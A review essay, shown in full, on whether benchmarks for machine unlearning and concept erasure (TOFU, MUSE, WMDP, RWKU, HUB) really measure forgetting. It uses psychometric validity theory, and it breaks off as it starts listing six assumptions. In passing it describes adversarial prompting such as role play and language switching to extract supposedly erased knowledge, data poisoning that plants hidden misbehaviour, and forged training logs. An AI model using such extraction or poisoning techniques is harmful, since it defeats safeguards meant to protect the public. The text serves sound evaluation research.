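# Construct validity of benchmarks for machine unlearning and concept erasure

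## How unlearning and concept erasure are scored

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen data or knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Concept erasure is the same for image generators, where the target is a subject, an artist's style or a kind of content such as nudity. Researchers compare methods for both on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the model's outputs.

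Readers usually take a good benchmark score to mean that the model has unlearned the target. Nobody can observe that property directly, so it is a construct in the sense used in psychometrics, the study of how tests measure abilities and traits. A benchmark has construct validity to the degree that evidence and argument support interpreting its scores as a measure of the construct. Judging this requires knowing how the scores are produced.

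### Why developers want models to forget

Privacy was the first motivation for machine unlearning. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data deleted, and a company that trained a model on those data may have to remove them from the model too. Deletion requests arrive at different times, so the company can't always handle them together. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who ask 31 days apart. Each request has a 30-day limit, so the company must finish the first before the second arrives. Copyright holders have also sued over models trained on their books and code.

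Safety researchers instead want to remove knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Most chatbots already refuse such questions, but users find ways around refusals, and a model without the knowledge could not reveal it. Image generators raise both safety and copyright concerns because their makers collected training pictures from the internet, including violent and copyrighted ones.

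The cleanest way to remove material from a model is to delete it from the training data and train again. Retraining a large language model for each request costs too much, and often only the developer has the training data. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) adds that a single fact may come from many documents, and someone would have to find them all. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) points out that retraining an image generator on cleaned data is also expensive and may not work, because the generator can combine things it learned separately into a picture of something it never saw.

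So developers modify the model they have. These are the methods that come up most often in the debate about benchmarks:

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Runs training in reverse on the material to forget, so that its probability falls. Variants add ordinary training on other material, or a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions there. |
| NPO (negative preference optimization) | Treats the material as examples of bad answers and lowers its probability relative to the original model. The push weakens as the probability drops. |
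| SimNPO | A simpler NPO that drops the comparison with the original model and corrects for text length. |
| RMU | Pushes the model's internal activations on the target material away from their usual values and holds the others in place. |
| Refusal training | Fine-tunes the model to answer "I do not know" to questions about the target. |
| Input filter | Leaves the model alone and returns a fixed reply when a prompt touches the target. |
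| Task vectors (text and images) | Trains a copy further on the target, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. |
| ESD (images) | Fine-tunes the generator to steer away from whatever the concept's name would normally steer it towards. |
| UCE (images) | Calculates, in one step, new weights for the layers that connect words to parts of the picture. |
| RECE (images) | Repeats edits like UCE's, each time looking for text representations that still call up the concept and erasing those as well. |
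| STEREO (images) | Searches first for many prompts that bring the concept back, then erases against all of them together. |
| AdvUnlearn (images) | Fine-tunes the part of the generator that reads the prompt while an automated attacker keeps looking for prompts that defeat the erasure. |

These methods do very different things to a model but can still earn similar scores. The input filter is the extreme case because it leaves the weights unchanged. In the examples that *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) gives for one benchmark, the system prints a canned reply when the filter catches the question and otherwise prints the correct answer word for word.

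### The parts of a benchmark

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, break an unlearning benchmark into its components. A benchmark starts with a base model, sometimes with extra data that teach the model something it can later unlearn. It may also supply material for the unlearning method to work on. It always has test questions and metrics. Between these two steps, a judge decides whether an output contains the target. The judge can be a text-overlap formula, an image classifier or another language model.

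The forget set is the data or questions the model should lose, and the retain set is what it should keep. Both terms are used for training material and for test questions, which can differ a good deal. For example, a model may be trained on biology papers to unlearn a topic and then tested on multiple-choice questions that were not in the training material.

Some benchmarks also have a retain model, which is a reference model trained in the same way as the original but without the forget set. It is the nearest thing the field has to a correct answer, since it shows how a model behaves when it really never met the material. Whether a benchmark can have one depends on where the knowledge came from. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, separate benchmarks that first fine-tune new knowledge into a model, such as TOFU and MUSE, from those that work on off-the-shelf models,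 such as WMDP, RWKU and Who's Harry Potter. In the first group a retain model costs one extra round of fine-tuning. In the second it would take a full retraining, so those benchmarks do without, and researchers have to decide by other means what a good score looks like. (What "unlearned" should mean in the first place is also in dispute.)

The forgetting score that a benchmark reports under its ordinary prompts is its standard score.

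### TOFU, with one question worked through

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, as the field's de facto testbed. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) created it by having GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They then fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. Because the authors do not exist, the models cannot have read about them anywhere else. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors, and the retain model is a copy trained only on the rest.

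Each method gets two scores, model utility and forget quality. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on general facts, so a single value near zero makes the whole score low. Forget quality compares the unlearned model with the retain model.

One TOFU question is about the main genre of Carmen Montenegro, an invented writer. The stored answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", which is ten words long. The simplest way to mark a reply is ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. TOFU uses the recall version, which divides the length of that sequence by the length of the stored answer.

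Suppose an unlearned model produces the stored sentence but ends it with "Romance" instead of "historical fiction". The reply scores 0.8 because eight of the ten words match, although the fact is wrong. A reply of just "Historical fiction" reveals the correct answer but scores 0.2. "I do not know the answer" shares only the word "the" and scores 0.1. These replies are hypothetical, but real scores contain the same kind of noise. Llama-2-7B had a ROUGE score of 0.36 on TOFU's questions before training on any of the authors, and 0.98 afterwards.

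Maini and colleagues therefore built forget quality on another measure, the truth ratio. It sets the probability of wrong answers against the probability of a right one:

truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) ÷ P(paraphrased right answer | question)^(1/length)

The exponent keeps long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. The right answer appears as a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact stored wording. GPT-4 supplied the paraphrase and five wrong answers in the same form, one of which gives Montenegro's genre as romance. With invented numbers, four models might come out like this:

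| Model | Right answer | Average of five wrong answers | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on all authors | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Retain model | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.9 |
| Unlearned model A | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Unlearned model B, which produces gibberish | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.0 |

Unlearning has made Model A twelve times less likely to give the right answer, and it might pass on ROUGE-L. But it still assigns a true answer five times the probability of the average false one, exactly as it did before unlearning. The truth ratio is meant to detect such cases. Model B's result is close to the retain model's, but for a bad reason.

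One ratio says little, so forget quality uses the ratios for every question in the forget set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the unlearned model's ratios with the retain model's. For each model it takes the cumulative curve, F(x), which is the share of questions with a ratio at or below x, and finds the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

D = max |F_unlearned(x) − F_retain(x)|

Forget quality is the p-value of this test. A low value means that the two models are clearly different, and a high value means that the test found no clear difference. Maini and colleagues checked the measure on retain models trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data. None of the three had seen the authors in question, so the p-values between them should have been high, and they ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. On the smallest forget set, all four unlearning methods they tried scored below 0.05.

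However, the p-value depends on the number of questions. By the formula in the TOFU appendix, a gap must be about 0.30 to be significant at the 5% level with the 40 questions of the smallest forget set, but only about 0.10 with the 400 questions of the largest. Two models with the same forget quality on sets of different sizes are therefore not necessarily equally close to the retain model, and a high value on 40 questions is weak evidence that an unlearned model matches the retain model.

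### The other text benchmarks

MUSE tests unlearning on real text, using BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter novels. It fine-tunes base models that were not trained on either source and scores the results on six criteria. One criterion is verbatim memory, for which the model is given the opening of a passage and ROUGE-L compares its continuation with the original. Another is knowledge, for which ROUGE scores the model's answers to questions that GPT-4 wrote from the text. Three others reflect the developer's concerns, namely whether the model still performs well on the retain set and whether unlearning works with larger forget sets and with several requests in a row.

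The remaining criterion is privacy, and it relies on membership inference. This is a way of guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data, on the principle that models assign unusually high probability to text they trained on. MUSE looks at the least probable words in each passage and asks how well they separate the forget set from similar articles the model never saw. The result is an AUC, on which 0.5 means no better than guessing, and MUSE then expresses it relative to the retain model:

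privacy leakage = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retain) ÷ AUC_retain

The ideal value is zero. A strongly negative value means that traces of training remain, and a strongly positive one means that the model now gives the texts implausibly low probability, which also makes them identifiable.

MUSE shows why a retain model matters. On the news articles, its retain model scores 20.8 out of 100 for verbatim memory and 33.1 for knowledge, against 58.4 and 63.9 for the model trained on them. Zero is the wrong goal because a model that was not trained on the articles can still get some words right. Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO both scored 0.0 on both measures, but they also scored 0.0 on the retain set, which means they had ruined the model. Gradient ascent still had the best privacy score of the eight methods on news, at 5.2%.

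The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is about hazardous knowledge. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected 4,157 four-option questions from specialists: 1,520 in biology, 2,225 in cybersecurity and 412 in chemistry. A public list of dangerous facts would help attackers, so the questions instead cover precursors, neighbours and components of such facts. The metric is accuracy, the share of questions for which the model gives the correct letter, from A to D, the highest probability. Guessing yields 25%, so a score near 25% is treated as success. MMLU, a general knowledge test, serves as the retain set.

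Li and colleagues introduced WMDP together with CUT, an activation-steering method closely related to RMU. CUT lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. Its overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. To test whether WMDP is a fair proxy for more dangerous knowledge, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Accuracy on these was similar to accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that results on the milder questions carry over to dangerous ones, but it doesn't show whether they carry over to other ways of asking, because the withheld questions have the same format.

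Li and colleagues also reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need. That inference is sensible for a model that never had the knowledge, but it needs more support when someone has trained the model until it fails on this material. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still measures the removal of hazardous knowledge by accuracy on WMDP and MMLU.

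RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) gives the developer the name of a famous person, such as Stephen King, but no forget data. The developer must find a way to remove the model's knowledge of that person. Jin and colleagues chose 200 people and wrote 13,131 test prompts, keeping only questions that Llama 3 8B could answer before unlearning. Some prompts are fill-in-the-blank sentences, some are plain questions, and more than half are adversarial, using nine techniques such as role play, hints or a switch of language. The benchmark scores all of them by ROUGE-L recall and adds membership inference as a supplementary test. A further 11,379 prompts cover neighbouring facts. After King is unlearned, the model should be unable to name the author of *The Shining* but still able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film.

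Scores can differ sharply between question formats. After refusal training, Llama 3's score fell from 76.4 to 13.4 on plain questions but only from 85.9 to 72.7 on fill-in-the-blank items, so a benchmark with only plain questions would have counted the unlearning as a success.

The oldest of the five is *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), in which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a language model forget the novels. Their model originally completed a sentence about Harry's two best friends with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, but after the procedure it completed the sentence with a talking cat and a dragon. According to Thaker and colleagues, the benchmark has 300 such prompts, and GPT-4 grades the replies from 0 to 5. Standard tests of common sense and general knowledge measure whether the rest of the model still works.

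### Image benchmarks

For image generators, the standard score is usually a detector rate. A classifier checks the images generated from the benchmark's prompts, and the score is the share in which it detects the target. Lower is better. When the prompts are meant to provoke the target, papers often call this rate the attack success rate.

I2P, the usual test for unwanted imagery, contains 4,703 prompts that tend to make image generators produce offensive or disturbing pictures. UnlearnCanvas, a dataset of stylized images, is used to test the erasure of artistic styles and objects. It measures how often the target still appears, the quality of other images, resistance to attack, and how much computation erasure takes.

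*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces HUB, the most extensive of the three. It has 33 targets: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten pieces of intellectual property, such as protected characters, and three kinds of unsafe content. Each target has 16,000 prompts. A language model wrote 10,000 of them to replace the "a photo of" formula used in earlier work. Another 5,000 are translations into five European languages, and an attack algorithm generated the last 1,000.

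HUB scores methods from six perspectives. Three measure whether the concept is removed under ordinary, translated and adversarial prompts. The other three measure whether pictures still match the rest of the prompt, whether related concepts survive (for example, Minnie Mouse after Mickey is erased), and how much computing the method needs. Ready-made classifiers detect celebrities and unsafe content. For styles and characters, a vision-language model compares the new picture with three that the generator made before erasure. This model was right on about 83% of test images. HUB has no retain model, so it compares the generator after erasure with one that still has the concept.

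Two other measures appear in nearly every paper on concept erasure, and both are about what the generator keeps. The CLIP score uses CLIP, a model that places pictures and texts in one numerical space, to measure how close a picture lies to its prompt. Higher is better. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two collections of pictures. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of features, and FID measures how far apart the two collections are in the average (μ) and the spread (Σ) of those features:

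FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

FID usually compares generated images with real photographs of everyday scenes, and a lower score is better. A generator can therefore do well on FID and CLIP score and still draw poor pictures for prompts close to the erased concept, which is why Moon and colleagues rate the quality of those pictures separately. Common practice is still narrower than HUB. The library that Mansi and colleagues released in September 2026 measures erasure by the success rate on I2P and quality mainly by FID and CLIP score, and it tests robustness with separate attacks. Its public leaderboard covers only one target, nudity.

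### What the benchmark authors warned about

The WMDP paper, as quoted by Thaker and colleagues, warns that testing on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Li and colleagues, who built the benchmark, also concede that four-option questions may miss dangers that show only in longer tasks. Many of their biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the training data, so a correct answer may reflect a memorized phrase more than understanding. When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on cybersecurity text, its score recovered. They concluded that their method offers no protection once a developer has published the weights.

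Maini and colleagues note that, like model B in the table above, a model that produces gibberish or even has random weights can match the retain model's truth ratios and so score high on forget quality. They therefore read forget quality only together with model utility, on which such a model scores badly. This exposes a model that is broken in general, but it is less clear that it would expose one that breaks down only on the forget set. Maini and colleagues also note that TOFU covers only knowledge from fine-tuning, which may behave differently from knowledge learned in a model's main training, and they cite a proof that in some settings nobody can verify unlearning by examining the finished model.

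In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich caution that their evaluation could miss "more adversarial means of extracting information". Lee and colleagues note that MUSE does not test for information in a model's internal activations and provides no formal guarantee.

Later users have mostly ignored these warnings. Thaker and colleagues cite four papers that evaluate unlearning only on WMDP, and they find that most work on these benchmarks treats the scores as measures of success without question.

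## What "unlearned" could mean, and what validity requires

Anyone who treats a benchmark score as a measure of success is inferring a property that nobody can observe from a model's behavior on one test. Psychologists worked out how to defend such inferences in the 1950s, for tests of personality and intelligence, and researchers now apply their standards to AI benchmarks. Unlearning adds another difficulty because people disagree about what must be true of a model for it to count as having "unlearned" something.

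### Construct validity in psychology

Some tests need little theory. An employer who tests applicants with wooden blocks needs only for the scores to predict good work, and can check that directly. A spelling test is adequate if its words fairly sample the words pupils should know. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with cases where neither an outside criterion nor a defined pool of questions fully captures the quality of interest.

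Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. The scores can be used to predict sweating without deciding what the test measures. But anyone who claims that it measures proneness to anxiety needs to consider whether it measures academic ambition instead. Further findings can favour one explanation. In the example, anxiety explains the results better than ambition does, because the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with vocational aims.

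Cronbach and Meehl call the laws that relate a construct to observable things and to other constructs its nomological network. The network gives the construct its meaning, and at least some of its laws must involve observable things. Researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking them. In a rough network for unlearning, a model that has lost the fact that Stephen King wrote *The Shining* should be unable to name the author when the question is reworded or asked in French. It should also fail on questions whose answers depend on that fact, and it should need about as much training to learn the fact as a model that never knew it.

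One of their checks on validity is to coach pupils for the test. If coaching raises pupils' scores and also improves their schoolwork, the test measures something real. If it raises only the scores, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. Unlearning resembles coaching in reverse. A developer deliberately lowers a score, and we need to know whether anything besides the score went down.

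Cronbach and Meehl also warn that researchers cannot publicly validate a construct unless its users accept much the same network. One psychologist may use "aggressiveness" only for open assault, while another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Disputes about whether a model has "unlearned" something often have this form.

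Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describes the network's practical weakness as the lack of a methodology. Campbell and Fiske (1959) supplied one in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, both of which affect the scores. To separate their effects, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and compares the correlations. If measures of the same trait by different methods agree, that is convergent evidence. If they also agree more closely than measures of different traits do, that is discriminant evidence.

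Real tests often fail this check. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The ratings apparently depended far more on the method than on either trait.

The same comparison is possible for unlearning, with the loss of a given topic as the trait and the question format as the method. RWKU's refusal-trained model failed most plain questions but still completed most fill-in-the-blank sentences, so the two methods do not converge. CUT's result on WMDP raises a problem of discriminant validity, because accuracy on MMLU's ordinary virology questions collapsed along with accuracy on the hazardous ones. CUT may have removed much more than the hazardous knowledge the score is meant to measure.

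Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, divides threats to validity into two kinds. Construct underrepresentation means that the test omits important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the scores, which can raise or lower them. For example, needlessly hard wording in a science test gives poor readers scores that are too low for their knowledge of science, and clues in a test's format give some people scores that are too high.

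Unlike most benchmarks, unlearning benchmarks count a low score on the target as success, so any difficulty unrelated to the target knowledge makes the method look better. If unlearning leaves a model unable to use the lettered-answer format whenever a biological term appears, its accuracy drops and the developer gets credit for removing knowledge, even if the knowledge remains.

Messick admits that people can disagree about which variance is irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader ability to use mathematics. Refusals raise the same problem in unlearning. A refusal is the right behaviour if the construct is "the system does not reveal X", but irrelevant variance if the construct is "the knowledge of X is gone".

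Messick locates validity in the interpretation of scores, so the same test can be valid for one conclusion and invalid for another. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned this view into a procedure of writing out the interpretation as an argument and using its assumptions to decide what evidence is needed. Kane observed that the literature explained how to collect many kinds of evidence but gave less help in choosing the kinds a particular case requires. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, distinguishes four inferences in such arguments: from a performance to a score, from the score to performance on similar questions, from performance on similar questions to performance outside the test, and finally to a decision. According to *Applying the Argument-Based Approach to Validation With Clinical Outcome Assessments*, the US Food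 and Drug Administration has adopted this approach in draft guidance on measuring how patients feel and function.

Machine learning is borrowing a demanding standard from psychology, and psychologists often fail to meet it themselves. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers test their measures against a nomological network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that modern statistical versions of Campbell and Fiske's matrix often fail to produce a solution, and that experts disagree about how to set them up.

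### Validity in AI evaluation

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) lists a 2019 paper by Jacobs and Wallach among the works that showed machine learning needs a theory of validity. It also discusses later work by Wallach and colleagues, who borrowed from political science the distinction between a "background concept", the loose cluster of meanings that people attach to a word, and an explicit definition. Researchers must define the concept explicitly before they choose what to measure, and Wallach and colleagues criticize AI evaluations for merging these two steps. Many unlearning papers merge them by going straight from "make the model forget X" to a ROUGE score.

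Salaudeen and colleagues begin by asking whether a claim concerns a criterion, which people can measure directly, or a construct, which they cannot. Suppose an AI system solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The claim that it can also solve textbook linear algebra exercises is about a criterion, and a researcher can test it by giving the system the exercises. The claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert is about a construct and needs much more support, including convergent and discriminant evidence. A benchmark may support the narrow claim even if it fails to support the broad one.

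The distinction between a criterion and a construct helps in interpreting WMDP scores. "The model scores 26% on these questions" is a claim about a criterion. "The model would score about 26% on new questions of the same kind" is also about a criterion, but it needs evidence that the original questions are a fair sample. "The model lacks hazardous knowledge" is a claim about a construct. Salaudeen and colleagues quote Cronbach and Meehl's remark that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences".

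How often do the makers of benchmarks defend such inferences? Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed benchmarks for language models from six leading conferences. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024, narrowed these by keyword and with the help of a language model, and had 29 experts examine the 445 that remained. These are some of their findings:

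| Feature | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark is supposed to measure | 78.2% |
| Give evidence that the benchmark is a valid measure of it | 53.4% |
| Compare the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Choose questions only because they were easy to obtain | 12.3% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned a contested concept, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. Two reviewers coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The figures cover language-model benchmarks in general, so the shares for unlearning could be higher or lower.

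Two of the eight recommendations by Bean and colleagues are especially relevant to unlearning. One is to define the phenomenon, including what it excludes. The other is to measure only that phenomenon, for instance by testing separately whether a model can handle the answer format. They also warn that when many researchers try to improve the same score, their techniques become specialized to that test. This can happen to an unlearning method if its developers keep adjusting it until the model fails the benchmark's own questions.

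### Retraining as the definition

Unlearning does have a precise definition. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, state it as follows. Let D be the training data, F the forget set, and R the data that remain when F is taken out of D. Training is partly random, because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary, so training on R does not lead to one particular model. It leads to a probability distribution over possible models. Write Θ_R for a model drawn from that distribution and Θ′ for the model that comes out of the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if the two have the same distribution:

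L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R)

Here L stands for the distribution of a random model. Large models can rarely meet this condition, so most work accepts approximate unlearning, which requires only that some measure of distance between the distributions stay within a tolerance τ:

Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

The distance can be measured between the models' weights or between their behaviour on some range of prompts. Yoon and colleagues allow many distance measures but always require comparison with a retrained model.

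A popular version comes from differential privacy, a theory of how to limit what a computation reveals about any one person's data. It uses two small numbers, ε and δ, and requires for every set S of possible models that

Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ

and that the same hold with Θ′ and Θ_R exchanged. For example, let S be all models that correctly answer a certain question about Carmen Montenegro, and suppose that 20% of retrained models would be in it. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the share of unlearned models that answer correctly must lie between about 18% and 22%. With ε = 5, the factor e^ε is about 148, and the share could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 99.5%. A guarantee of this kind is therefore only as informative as its ε is small.

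Under this definition, a model can fail by forgetting too much as well as too little. If retrained models would answer a question 20% of the time, a model that never answers it has not unlearned correctly, even if its forgetting score is good. TOFU's forget quality uses the same idea but tests much less. It compares one unlearned model with one retain model on one statistic, whereas the definition covers every possible behaviour across all the models that training could have produced.

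### Why the weights alone are not enough

Even a perfect match with a retrained model might not prove that anyone removed anything. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, base this argument on how training works. At each step a computer takes a small batch of b examples, calculates for each one the change in weights that would reduce the error, and applies the average:

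w_(t+1) = w_t − η · (1/b) · Σ ∇L(w_t, x_i)

In this formula, w_t is the set of weights at step t, x_i is an example, ∇L is the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest) and η sets the size of the step. A batch affects the weights only through its average gradient, and quite different batches can have nearly the same average.

Suppose a user asks a company to delete the record x*. The company has logged the weights and batch at each training step. In the log, it replaces each batch that contains x* with one that lacks x* but produces almost the same update. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. An inspector who recomputes the steps will find that each one matches the log to within normal hardware rounding error. The forged log describes a training run without x* that ends in the company's original weights.

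So training with x* and training without it can produce the same weights. If "unlearned" means "has weights that training without x* could have given", the company's model already qualifies without any change. Thudi and colleagues tested this kind of forging on standard models and datasets and found it feasible. They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure and that a company can support a claim of unlearning only by letting outsiders audit what it did.

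Several later papers dispute how practical forging is. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing forgeries are easy to detect because the substitute gradients do not match the originals closely enough. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) proved under mild assumptions that the volume of suitable substitute data points shrinks in proportion to ε^((d−r)/2), where ε is the permitted mismatch between gradients, d is the number of dimensions of the data, and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 20, cutting ε to a tenth cuts the volume by a factor of ten billion. A company could still construct a substitute deliberately, but the substitute would probably look unlike normal data, and an auditor could test for that.

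These replies make audits more promising, which is also what Thudi and colleagues wanted. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes verifying the unlearning process with cryptographic proofs, and includes defences against two known forging techniques. None of this helps people who run unlearning benchmarks, because they have only the finished model.

The forgery argument weakens definitions based on distributions less than those based on weights. A company that does nothing does not change the distribution of its models, and ordinary training on R would seldom select the forged batches. Thudi and colleagues answer that a trainer could in principle rig the sampling so that the distributions match too. But that would no longer be the ordinary training procedure. A definition based on distributions can therefore withstand the argument, but unlearning remains difficult to verify because an evaluator normally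 receives one model and cannot see the distribution it came from. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that definitions tied to retraining generally cannot be audited. Instead of relying on the unknown retrained model, it tests the outputs for statistical independence and shows that passing this test implies approximate unlearning when the model also stays useful.

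If a model recites a novel that appeared only in the data it was supposed to unlearn, the benchmark provides strong evidence that the novel's influence remains. The model's failure to recite the novel would be much weaker evidence that the influence is gone.

### Different aims under one name

Much of the research on language models does not aim at a match with retraining at all. Yoon and colleagues sort it by intent:

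- Likelihood suppression lowers the probability of certain outputs. Gradient ascent and NPO belong here.
- Obfuscation disturbs the model's internal activations, so that its replies on the topic become unreliable. This is the approach of the WMDP paper.
- Editing replaces one answer with another, as Eldan and Russinovich did with Harry Potter.
- Refusal training teaches the model to decline or to plead ignorance.
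- Filters and similar devices control a system's replies while it runs.

The categories overlap, and Yoon and colleagues value all of these aims but object to giving them the same name. A request to delete particular records specifies both the target and the standard of success, but a request to "forget bomb-making" leaves both open, because someone must decide whether it covers only step-by-step instructions or also much of ordinary chemistry. If a model should forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? Such questions require a policy because the training data cannot settle them.

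The difference matters in practice when data have taught a model something more general than their own content. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by a competitor's model. The competitor demands that the company remove them. The company could make its model fail on those exact problems but leave its improved mathematical skill intact. The model would then pass an unlearning benchmark that tests only those problems, but it would fail the retraining standard, because a model that never saw the solutions would be worse at mathematics generally.

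Data poisoning, in which someone plants training examples to cause a hidden misbehaviour, is a real case of the same kind. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the misbehaviour when the forget set contained only planted examples.

Yoon and colleagues find that the main text benchmarks measure different things:

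- TOFU comes closest to the retraining definition, because forget quality is a comparison with a retain model. Several later papers, however, use TOFU's questions without that comparison and simply reward wrong answers.
- MUSE is mixed. It judges privacy leakage against the retain model, but it treats lower ROUGE scores on the forget set as better, even though its own retain model scores well above zero.
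- RWKU has no retain model and measures how robustly a model withholds knowledge about a person.
- WMDP has no defined set of training data to delete, so it measures reduced performance in a dangerous field.

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified forget set, with retraining as the standard. Papers with that aim should name their reference model, or the best available substitute, and report how far the unlearned model is from it. They should also test for general skills that the forget set may have taught. Other papers should use different terms. Yoon and colleagues would accept qualified ones such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", provided that each is tied to its own standard of evidence.

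### Why safety researchers might reject the retraining standard

A developer who worries about biological weapons has little reason to care whether an unlearned model matches a retrained one. On this view, the right standard is loss of capability, however the developer achieves it. Suppose the developer deletes a thousand papers about a dangerous virus and retrains from scratch. Textbooks and review articles remain in the data, so the new model may still answer the dangerous questions. If it does, retraining has failed as a safety measure, yet the retraining standard counts the result as perfect because no trace of the deleted papers is left. That standard would also count a model that has lost the capability altogether as badly unlearned, because it does worse on those questions than the retrained model.

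Yoon and colleagues anticipate much of this. They grant that a retrained model can repeat information from permitted sources, that it may invent false answers where it lacks the facts, and that retraining a leading model is often impossible. They also accept that keeping a system from revealing something is often enough when disclosure is the only risk. They answer that these are matters of policy and should have another name. That settles the vocabulary but does not answer the safety researchers' main point that matching a retrained model is the wrong goal for their purpose.

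The reply is less convincing where Yoon and colleagues say that a model must be indistinguishable from a retrained one when its use requires robustness against later changes to the model. A retrained model can keep a dangerous capability that it learned from permitted data, so indistinguishability does not guarantee safety. It is also unnecessary, because a model could lack the capability and still differ from a retrained one in many other ways.

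Giving up the retraining standard does not make the evidence easier to obtain, though. To claim that a model has lost a capability is to claim that people who want it cannot get it out of the model, and some of them will try rephrasing, multi-step tasks and further training. A low score on ordinary prompts is a small part of that case. Each possible claim needs its own reference standard and evidence, and the benchmarks supply these to different degrees:

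| Claim | Reference standard | Evidence needed | What the benchmarks supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal: the forget set no longer influences the model | Models retrained without the forget set | Behaviour close to theirs on the target, on general ability and on any wider skills the data taught, plus an audit of the procedure | TOFU and MUSE compare some outputs with a retain model. None audits the procedure. |
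| Privacy: nobody can tell that a text was in the training data | Models retrained without the text | Membership inference results close to those for the retain model | MUSE. RWKU uses membership inference without a retain model. |
| Loss of capability: the model cannot help with a task | A model that never had the capability, or a stated limit on an attacker's time and money | Failure in many formats and on whole tasks, and after recovery tests within the limit | WMDP covers one question format and RWKU several. Neither standard score includes further training. |
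| Suppression: the system does not show the target under ordinary prompts | A written policy on what it may show | Outputs on a fair sample of ordinary prompts, and a judge of known accuracy | All of them to some extent, each for its own prompts |
| Editing: the model gives a chosen new answer | The new answer and whatever follows from it | Consistent replies to paraphrases and to questions that depend on the change | None scores this directly |

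### From a chance score on WMDP to missing knowledge

To illustrate Kane's procedure, suppose a developer reports that a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions has fallen to chance, and concludes that the model lacks the knowledge. This inference requires at least six assumptions.

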